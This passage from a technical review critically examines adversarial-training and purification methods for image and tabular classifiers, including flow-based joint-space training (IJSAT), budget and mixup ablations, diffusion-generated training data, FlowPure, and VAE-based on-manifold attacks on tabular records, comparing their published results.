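The other comparison of generators uses DMAT, which attacks the pixels in one copy of an image and the latent code in another. To run it on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues built a small counterpart to OM-ImageNet. They chose SNGAN, a GAN that stabilizes training by limiting how sharply its discriminator can respond to changes in an image, because its code is much shorter than StyleGAN's. For every training photograph, they searched for the code whose image came closest, using the same formula as Lin and colleagues. The classifier trained on these reconstructions, and they tested it on ordinary photographs. They then trained a second version with the flow:

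| Test | Pixel changes only | DMAT, GAN | DMAT, flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.15 | 82.77 | 86.49 |
| PGD-20 | 49.85 | 45.01 | 49.58 |
| AutoAttack | 44.71 | 34.08 | 43.37 |
| JSA-50 | 45.71 | 36.78 | 42.09 |
| Elastic | 45.16 | 56.72 | 59.71 |
| JPEG | 26.76 | 38.42 | 26.75 |
| L2 | 18.75 | 28.60 | 18.80 |

Replacing the GAN with the flow raised clean accuracy by 3.7 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.3 points. But it lowered accuracy by 11.7 points under the JPEG attack and 9.8 points under the L2 attack. Average accuracy over the seven tests rose by only 0.6 points, so whether the flow is better here depends on which attacks matter most.

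Compared with pixel training, the flow version of DMAT gained 2.3 points of clean accuracy and 14.6 points under the elastic attack. Its JPEG and L2 results were within 0.05 points of pixel training's, and it did slightly worse under PGD, AutoAttack and the joint attack. The latent changes seem to have made the classifier more robust to warping and little else.

The elastic results also suggest that exact codes are not the main source of this gain. DMAT with the GAN beat pixel training by 11.6 points even though the GAN reconstructs images imperfectly, and the flow added only three more points. TRADES reached 54.73% with no generator. The joint attack with a GAN scored 39.35%, 17 points below DMAT with a GAN. Both of these GAN-based classifiers trained on inexact images, so something other than exactness must explain most of the difference between them. The absence of pixel noise in DMAT's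 latent copies may be one reason.

*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* is further evidence that the variety of changes may matter more than exact codes. It uses a generative model with a disentangled latent space, in which different parts of the code control different features, and reports better clean accuracy and more robustness to unseen attacks. It attributes the robustness to training on many kinds of changes, from low-level to high-level. This evidence is indirect because the paper does not compare an exact generator with an inexact one.

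Lau and colleagues observe in their training curves that adding the joint attack improves robustness to PGD most for DMAT, and they take this as evidence that the exact manifold helps. In their final results, the gain under PGD-20 was 4.6 points for DMAT and 3.3 points for plain adversarial training. But DMAT was the only method in that comparison whose original version trained on reconstructions, so part of its larger gain may come from training on real photographs again.

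Lau and colleagues describe the flow version of DMAT as DMAT with an exact manifold but label it "DMAT + JSA", so it is also unclear what that version contained. If they replaced DMAT's separate latent copies with joint examples, the two versions of DMAT differed in their attack as well as their generator.

### A larger pixel budget

Joint training allows more total change than pixel training, and a larger budget alone could make a classifier more robust. To check this, Lau and colleagues trained two more classifiers on pixel changes, with budgets of 16/255 and 32/255:

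| Test | Pixel, 8/255 | Pixel, 16/255 | Pixel, 32/255 | Joint, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.15 | 68.91 | 37.11 | 82.75 |
| PGD-20 | 49.85 | 52.78 | 31.67 | 53.15 |
| AutoAttack | 44.71 | 47.32 | 28.91 | 47.47 |
| JSA-50 | 45.71 | 47.95 | 30.14 | 47.10 |
| Elastic | 45.16 | 47.09 | 21.67 | 59.67 |
| JPEG | 26.76 | 32.97 | 10.06 | 28.79 |
| L2 | 18.75 | 27.02 | 11.06 | 22.69 |

They conclude that the gains do not come merely from a larger budget. The results support this for clean accuracy, where joint training beat the 16/255 classifier by 13.8 points, and for the elastic attack, where it won by 12.6. The other gains are less specific to joint training. The 16/255 classifier, trained with twice the pixel budget, had about the same accuracy as joint training under PGD and AutoAttack, and was over four points better under the JPEG and L2 attacks. It was even slightly better under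 the joint attack, although it had never trained on latent perturbations.

Lau and colleagues did not test any budget between 8/255 and 16/255. If the flow were the identity map, the joint budgets would amount to a pixel budget of about 13/255, so a fair comparison would most likely use a budget in this range. A classifier trained at 10/255 or 12/255 might gain some of the 16/255 classifier's robustness while keeping much of the clean accuracy that classifier lost.

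Matching the budgets properly requires the pixel size of the joint perturbation, which Lau and colleagues do not report. Results from Yüksel and colleagues, who used a different flow, give a rough idea. Their adversarial latent changes had an L2 length of at most 1.0 and moved the pixels by 4.61 on average, while random latent noise of length 10 moved them by 4.18. If Lau and colleagues' flow behaved similarly and pixel changes grew in proportion to latent ones, their full latent change, with a length of 1.11, would move the pixels by something between 0.46 and 5.1:

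| Source of the change | L2 pixel change |
|---|---|
| Latent change of length 1.11, in a random direction | about 0.46 |
| Latent change of length 1.11, along the gradient | about 5.1 |
| Pixel budget of 8/255, fully used | 1.74 |
| Pixel budget of 16/255, fully used | 3.48 |

The joint attack moves every code entry by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, so its effect should fall between the first two rows. So the latent part could be much smaller than the pixel part, or larger than any change in the 16/255 control.

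In discussing this control, Lau and colleagues give the latent budget as 0.002, almost certainly a misprint for 0.02. If 0.002 were correct, the latent change would move the pixels by at most about 0.5, and joint training would differ much less from pixel training.

Yüksel and colleagues' results support Lau and colleagues' conclusion about clean accuracy. When they trained a classifier on pixel changes with an L2 budget of 2.0, its clean accuracy fell to 75.7%. Clean accuracy rose to 96.6% with their latent changes, even though these were more than twice as large in pixel terms. The direction of a change clearly matters as well as its length. This is good evidence for using a trained flow's directions, but it does not show that the codes have to be exact.

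### The contribution of Robust Mixup

IJSAT also blends images before the attack, and Lau and colleagues tested this step separately. The middle column is the usual order, with blending after the attack:

| Test | Joint training alone | Blending after the attack | Blending before the attack (IJSAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.75 | 83.08 | 83.16 |
| PGD-20 | 53.15 | 53.12 | 53.68 |
| AutoAttack | 47.47 | 47.59 | 47.58 |
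| JSA-50 | 47.10 | 47.04 | 47.43 |
| Elastic | 59.67 | 59.65 | 59.74 |
| JPEG | 28.79 | 28.56 | 30.01 |
| L2 | 22.69 | 23.56 | 23.18 |

Blending before the attack raised accuracy by 0.53 points under PGD and 0.11 points under AutoAttack compared with joint training alone, or 53 and 11 images on a test set of 10,000. Blending adds little, since joint training alone had already raised accuracy by 3.30 and 2.76 points over pixel training.

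Lau and colleagues say that blending after the attack reduces robustness. In their results, robustness fell by 0.03 points under PGD and rose by 0.12 under AutoAttack, so any harm was too small to detect. This is unsurprising, since most of their blends consist almost entirely of one photograph.

They also claim that Robust Mixup reduces robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while the classifier keeps improving on its training images. In their plot of accuracy under PGD during training, joint training without blending starts to lose accuracy after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 75. Blending after the attack slows the decline, and blending before the attack appears to prevent the decline.

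This may be a real benefit, but the evidence is one training run for each method. Lau and colleagues also do not say whether their tables use the final classifier or the best one from each run. If they used the final one, stopping the other methods before the decline might remove most of IJSAT's half-point lead under PGD. A fair test would use separate validation images to choose the stopping point for every method.

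### Controls that would separate the causes

Yüksel and colleagues propose future work to separate the effect of exact coding from "any modeling gains". Neither their comparison with a VAE-GAN nor Lau and colleagues' comparison with a GAN isolates the effect of exact coding, because exactness, code length and model quality all changed together in both.

One transfer experiment comes closer to holding exactness constant. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 helped a house-number classifier more than a flow trained on house numbers did, although both flows encode images exactly. What a flow has learned therefore seems to matter even when the encoding is exact.

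The most direct test of invertibility would be to repeat joint training with an untrained flow. A Glow model with random weights has exact codes but has learned nothing about photographs. If joint training worked as well with it, exact codes or the extra perturbation would be enough to produce the gains. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) used an untrained flow to attack classifiers, and on CIFAR-10 the resulting images were far easier to detect as adversarial than those from a trained flow. A fair comparison in training would require adjusting the latent budget until both flows changed the pixels by the same amount.

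A fixed linear map would show whether a deep flow is necessary. Let m be the average training image and Σ the covariance of the pixel values:

$$G(z)=m+\Sigma^{1/2}z,\qquad G^{-1}(x)=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-m)$$

This map also gives exact codes, provided that Σ has an inverse, but it captures only how strongly pairs of pixel values vary together. Take two neighbouring pixels with equal variance and a correlation of 0.95. Their sum varies more than their difference by a factor of

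$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.95}{1-0.95}}\approx 6.2$$

A round latent budget therefore lets the two pixels brighten together about six times as far as they can move apart. The linear map already allows larger smooth changes than noisy ones, without any neural network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that image flows rely heavily on correlations between nearby pixels, so a linear map might reproduce a good part of the benefit. If the trained flow still did much better than the linear map under the elastic attack, that would be evidence that it had learned something more useful than these correlations.

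It is also possible to remove a GAN's reconstruction error without replacing the GAN. The attack can apply only the change in the GAN's output to the original photograph:

$$\hat{x}=x+\big[G(z+\lambda)-G(z)\big]+\delta$$

When λ and δ are zero, the result is the photograph itself. If this version closed most of the gap between the GAN and the flow, reconstruction error would be the main cause. If the gap remained, the more likely cause would be the directions in which the two models change an image. Researchers could also run the opposite test by adding the GAN's reconstruction error to the flow's training images and measuring how much accuracy falls.

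Pixel training should also use budgets matched to the joint attack. Researchers could record the average L2 and L∞ size of G(z + λ) + δ − x during joint training, then train separate classifiers on pixel changes of each size. Matching only the L∞ size could make the pixel attack far too strong, because a latent change may alter a few values a lot and most values very little. Results at several budgets between 8/255 and 16/255 would show whether joint training gives more robustness than pixel training at the same clean accuracy.

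### Repeated runs and replication

Lau and colleagues report one number per test, with no repeated runs or error bars. If they used all 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.5 points from the choice of images alone, and differences between training runs add to this. The gaps of six points or more between the GAN and the flow are probably real, but most of the differences in the Robust Mixup comparison could easily be due to chance.

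A limited search found no independent replication of IJSAT or its ablations. The earlier DMAT results in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* do not count as one, because four of that paper's five authors also worked on IJSAT. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, Lau and colleagues still give the exact manifold assumption as a reason for using a flow.

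## Other ways to use a generative model for robustness

Joint-space training runs its flow inside the training attack. Other researchers use a generative model to make extra images before training or to clean images before classification. Neither use requires an exact code for each image, so a flow's inverse offers little benefit.

### Extra training images

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) used a diffusion model to enlarge the training set. Wang and colleagues trained the model on CIFAR-10 and generated 50 million labelled images, 1,000 for each real one. They then ran adversarial training with pixel changes on a mixture of real and generated images. The diffusion model only has to turn random noise into images, so this method doesn't require finding the latent code of an existing photograph.

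The generated images start from random noise, so they can differ from the training photographs far more than a small latent budget allows. Unlike the joint attack's examples, they don't depend on the classifier, so researchers can generate them once and train many networks on them. However, random sampling does not search the manifold for the classifier's weak points.

The table compares IJSAT with other CIFAR-10 classifiers under AutoAttack at a pixel budget of 8/255. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the number of layers and the second is how many times wider they are than in the basic design:

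| Network and method | Training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, IJSAT | CIFAR-10 | 83.16 | 47.58 |
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 83.75 | 48.45 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 83.03 | 49.82 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | CIFAR-10 and other extra data | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
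| WideResNet-94-16, MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 and generated | 93.60 | 75.28 |

The second and third rows come from *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025), and the 2020 results come from an early edition of the RobustBench leaderboard. Wang and colleagues' result is listed in a later copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, and *Auto-ART* (2026) gives the same robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the highest figure, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, Amini and colleagues' modification of a network that Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained on generated images.

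Bunzel covers CIFAR-10 models published up to 2024, so a newer model may have beaten this record. An attack designed for MeanSparse might also lower the record accuracy. Some of the paper's chart captions give the highest robust accuracy as 64%, but this conflicts with the paper's text and with the leaderboard.

Much of the 27.7-point gap between IJSAT and the record comes from network size and data. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-70-16 without extra images accounts for roughly nine points, and training the larger network on generated images accounts for about 13.5 more. These figures are approximate because training methods also changed.

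Among the three ResNet-18 classifiers, IJSAT has the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues' plain adversarial training scored 0.9 points higher, while Lau and colleagues' own baseline scored 2.9 points lower than IJSAT, so ordinary training settings may matter as much as the flow. Li and colleagues report the version of each network that did best under PGD during training, which may raise their figures.

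AutoAttack at this budget tests only small pixel changes, while IJSAT's largest gain on CIFAR-10 was against elastic warping. The leaderboard results do not show whether training on generated images also protects against warping. Researchers could also combine the two methods by running the joint attack on generated images, since a flow can encode those too.

Generated images also seem to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel estimates from a similar network that an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would reach 95.34%, so Wang and colleagues' classifier loses about two points. IJSAT loses 11.5 points compared with an ordinary ResNet-18. The average loss is 7.6 points across the CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget of 8/255 that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100.

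### Cleaning images at test time

A purification defence tries to remove an adversarial perturbation before the classifier labels the image. One such method, DiffPure, adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation and then removes the noise with a diffusion model.

Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, use a continuous normalizing flow instead. Glow applies a fixed chain of layers, but a continuous flow moves an image gradually from time 0 to time 1. A neural network v gives the velocity at each moment:

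$$\frac{dx_t}{dt}=v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

In the first version of the method, x₀ is an attacked image and x₁ is the clean original. Training picks a random point on the straight line between them and teaches the network the direction to the original:

$$x_t=(1-t)x_0+t x_1,\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\|_2^2$$

If an attack raises a pixel value from 120 to 128, the value halfway along the line is 124 and the correct velocity is −8. At test time, the network receives only the attacked image and has to predict this velocity. Collaert and colleagues vary the size of the training attacks from zero upwards, so the network also learns to leave clean images nearly unchanged.

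The second version needs no attacked images for training. It blends the input with random noise in a mixture of 85% image and 15% noise. A flow trained to generate images from noise then turns the mixture back into a clean image, adding fresh noise along the way to make the result harder for an attacker to predict.

Collaert and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. In the PGD column, the attacker knows the classifier but not the filter. DiffHammer attacks the classifier and the filter together. A random filter can give different answers for the same image, so the last column counts an image as correct only if ten submissions all give the right label:

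| Filter | Clean | PGD, filter unknown | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, all ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.81 | 0.04 | not tested | not tested |
| FlowPure trained on PGD | 96.00 | 92.23 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| FlowPure with random noise | 89.60 | 88.81 | 43.12 | 21.87 |
| DiffPure | 89.99 | 89.10 | 40.64 | 17.70 |

The version of the filter trained on PGD examples does not reduce clean accuracy, and it recovers almost all the accuracy that PGD removes. But this protection nearly disappears when the attacker can compute gradients through the filter.

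The reason is that the system in use is f(P(x)), where P is the filter and f the classifier. Its robust accuracy depends on the hardest case for both together:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(P(x+\delta)),y\big)$$

An attack on f alone finds a change that fools f, but P may remove that change. The attack's failure would not rule out other changes within the budget that still fool f after passing through P. An evaluator therefore has to compute gradients through the generator as well. IJSAT uses no generator at test time, so AutoAttack already tests the whole system.

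Invertibility may make it harder for a filter to remove an attack. An exactly invertible map cannot send an attacked image and its original to the same output, because it could not then recover both. The first version of FlowPure can therefore shrink the difference between them but, apart from numerical error, cannot erase it. Adding noise destroys information, but it also lowers clean accuracy by about six points. With the noisy filter, only 74.59% of unaltered images get the right label all ten times.

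Gradients through a random, many-step filter are hard to compute, and shortcuts can make a defence look stronger than it is. The noisy version kept 73.95% average accuracy under BPDA, an attack that approximates these gradients, and 43.12% under DiffHammer. On CIFAR-100, its average accuracy under DiffHammer was 16.06%.

Collaert and colleagues accept that none of the filters they tested is practical against an attacker with full access, and say adversarial training still works better against such an attacker. They argue that attackers who don't know about the filter are more realistic. That may be true of some deployments, but the defence then depends on keeping the filter secret.

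### Projection with an autoencoder

Li and colleagues put the filter into adversarial training as well. They first train an autoencoder M to reproduce clean images, then run the attack and train the classifier through it:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(M(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big]$$

M is meant to pull attacked images back towards the manifold. A flow could not do this, because encoding and decoding an attacked image returns it unchanged. M can project images because it does not invert exactly, but this means it also changes clean images, and clean accuracy fell from 83.75% to 82.34%.

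Reported accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.45% to 82.20%, but Li and colleagues say the autoencoder has to stay hidden from the attacker. They suggest creating many decoy autoencoders and replacing the real one if an attacker discovers it. The 82.20% is therefore not comparable with IJSAT's 47.58%.

Their other experiments also show that the 82.20% accuracy under AutoAttack is far too high as a measure of robustness. When they attacked the defended network with PGD examples created on a separate ResNet-34, its accuracy was only 61.13%. Plain adversarial training without the autoencoder reached 61.27%, so the autoencoder gave no protection against this attack.

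The CIFAR-10 autoencoder is also very small, with three convolutional layers of three 3 × 3 kernels each and about 250 parameters in total. It is very unlikely to have learned what frogs and trucks look like, and probably works more like a simple image filter than a model of the data manifold.

### Changing a diffusion model's starting noise

The attack in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* is closer to flow-based latent training. It uses Stable Diffusion, which turns a text prompt and random noise into an image. Each prompt is "photo of a" followed by one of 1,000 object names. The attack keeps the prompt fixed and changes the starting noise by gradient descent, for up to 100 steps, until a detector of generated images classifies the result as a real photograph. The researchers made six successful examples for each prompt and added all 6,000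 to the detector's training data.

This attack needs no inverse because it starts from noise rather than a photograph that must be encoded. The label "fake" also stays correct however far the noise moves, because every output of Stable Diffusion is a generated image. A flow attack on a picture of a car, by contrast, may produce an image that no longer shows a car.

Fine-tuning the detector on these latent examples with LoRA, which adjusts a large network through a small set of added parameters, raised its average over eight generators to 94.63%. The gain depended partly on the fine-tuning method, since training only the detector's last layer on the same examples gave 84.07%. LoRA with pixel attacks reached at most 83.49%. After training on the latent examples, an attack that changes the noise fooled the detector 25% of the time, down from 75%.

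The method can only alter generated images. To make adversarial versions of real photographs, researchers would first have to find starting noise that reproduces each one. This would reintroduce reconstruction error, because Stable Diffusion decodes its final image with a VAE.

### Penalizing distance in feature space

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, keep the attack in pixel space but discourage it from leaving the manifold. They work with long-tailed data, in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Let φ(x) be the classifier's features for an image, meaning its last internal activations before the label. A small generator G_y for each class produces features typical of that class, and the attack solves

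$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)-c\,\min_z\|\phi(x+\delta)-G_y(z)\|_2^2\Big]$$

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The attack has to find only the nearest generated features, so it needs no exact code. The classifier still trains on the original photograph plus a small pixel change, and no reconstruction error enters the image. But the attack cannot make the large, natural-looking changes that a flow allows, because the usual pixel budget still applies.

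The generators may not describe a manifold at all. Xian and colleagues print their training objective as

$$\min_{G_y}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\|G_y(z)-\phi(x)\|_2^2$$

with a random z that is unrelated to x. The best solution is to ignore z and always return the average features of the class. If they trained the generators this way, the "manifold" for each class is close to a single point, and the penalty simply keeps attacked images near the class average.

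On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the manifold penalty alone raised class-averaged accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.3% to 19.4%, and accuracy on the rarest classes from 12.1% to 15.8%. The full method, which also spreads the classes evenly in feature space, reached 27.4% and 20.0%. The penalty alone therefore produced only a small part of the gain in class-averaged accuracy.

### Tables of data

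Pixel budgets at least limit how much an image changes, but the same distances can be almost meaningless in a table that mixes numbers and categories. Suppose a record encodes a person's job as one of three options, such as (0, 1, 0). Changing it to any other job produces an L2 change of √2, or about 1.41. A smaller budget therefore rules out every job change, however plausible, while a budget of √2 allows all of them. If the numbers are standardized, that budget also allows the person's age to change by about 1.41 standard deviations when nothing else changes.

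He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, use a VAE to attack records that contain both categories and numbers. The VAE converts each record into a continuous code, the attack changes the code, and the decoder returns a record with a valid value in every categorical field. They don't use the attack for training.

To check whether altered records still resemble the data, He and colleagues measure how far their codes lie from those of the training records. The table covers five of their six datasets, with a small neural network as the classifier. An outlier is an altered record too far from the data, and the last two columns give the percentage of records that fooled the classifier without becoming outliers:

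| Dataset | Categorical features | Outliers, PGD | Outliers, VAE | Success, PGD | Success, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 8 of 12 | 78.2 | 16.5 | 20.8 | 42.6 |
| Phishing websites | 29 of 86 | 100.0 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 80.6 |
| German (credit) | 11 of 19 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 9.4 |
| Electricity prices | 1 of 8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 62.6 | 77.8 |
| Pen-drawn digits | 0 of 16 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |

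On the two datasets with few or no categories, PGD almost never produced outliers. On the income and phishing data, most or all of the records it altered were outliers, and the VAE attack did far better. So staying near the data mattered most where ordinary distances were least suitable.

The comparison favours the VAE attack somewhat, because the attack and the outlier test use the same VAE. As printed, the test also compares the distance with a threshold meant for the squared distance. For the income data, whose codes have 16 entries, the limit on the distance would be 26.3 instead of about 5.1, so the true outlier rates may be higher.

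Approximate encoding can weaken an attack. On the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records, the VAE reproduced just 74% of the categorical values correctly, and its attack rarely succeeded. A flow would remove the reconstruction error, but it would first need a continuous representation of the categories, and it would have to learn a useful latent distance from the same 1,000 records.
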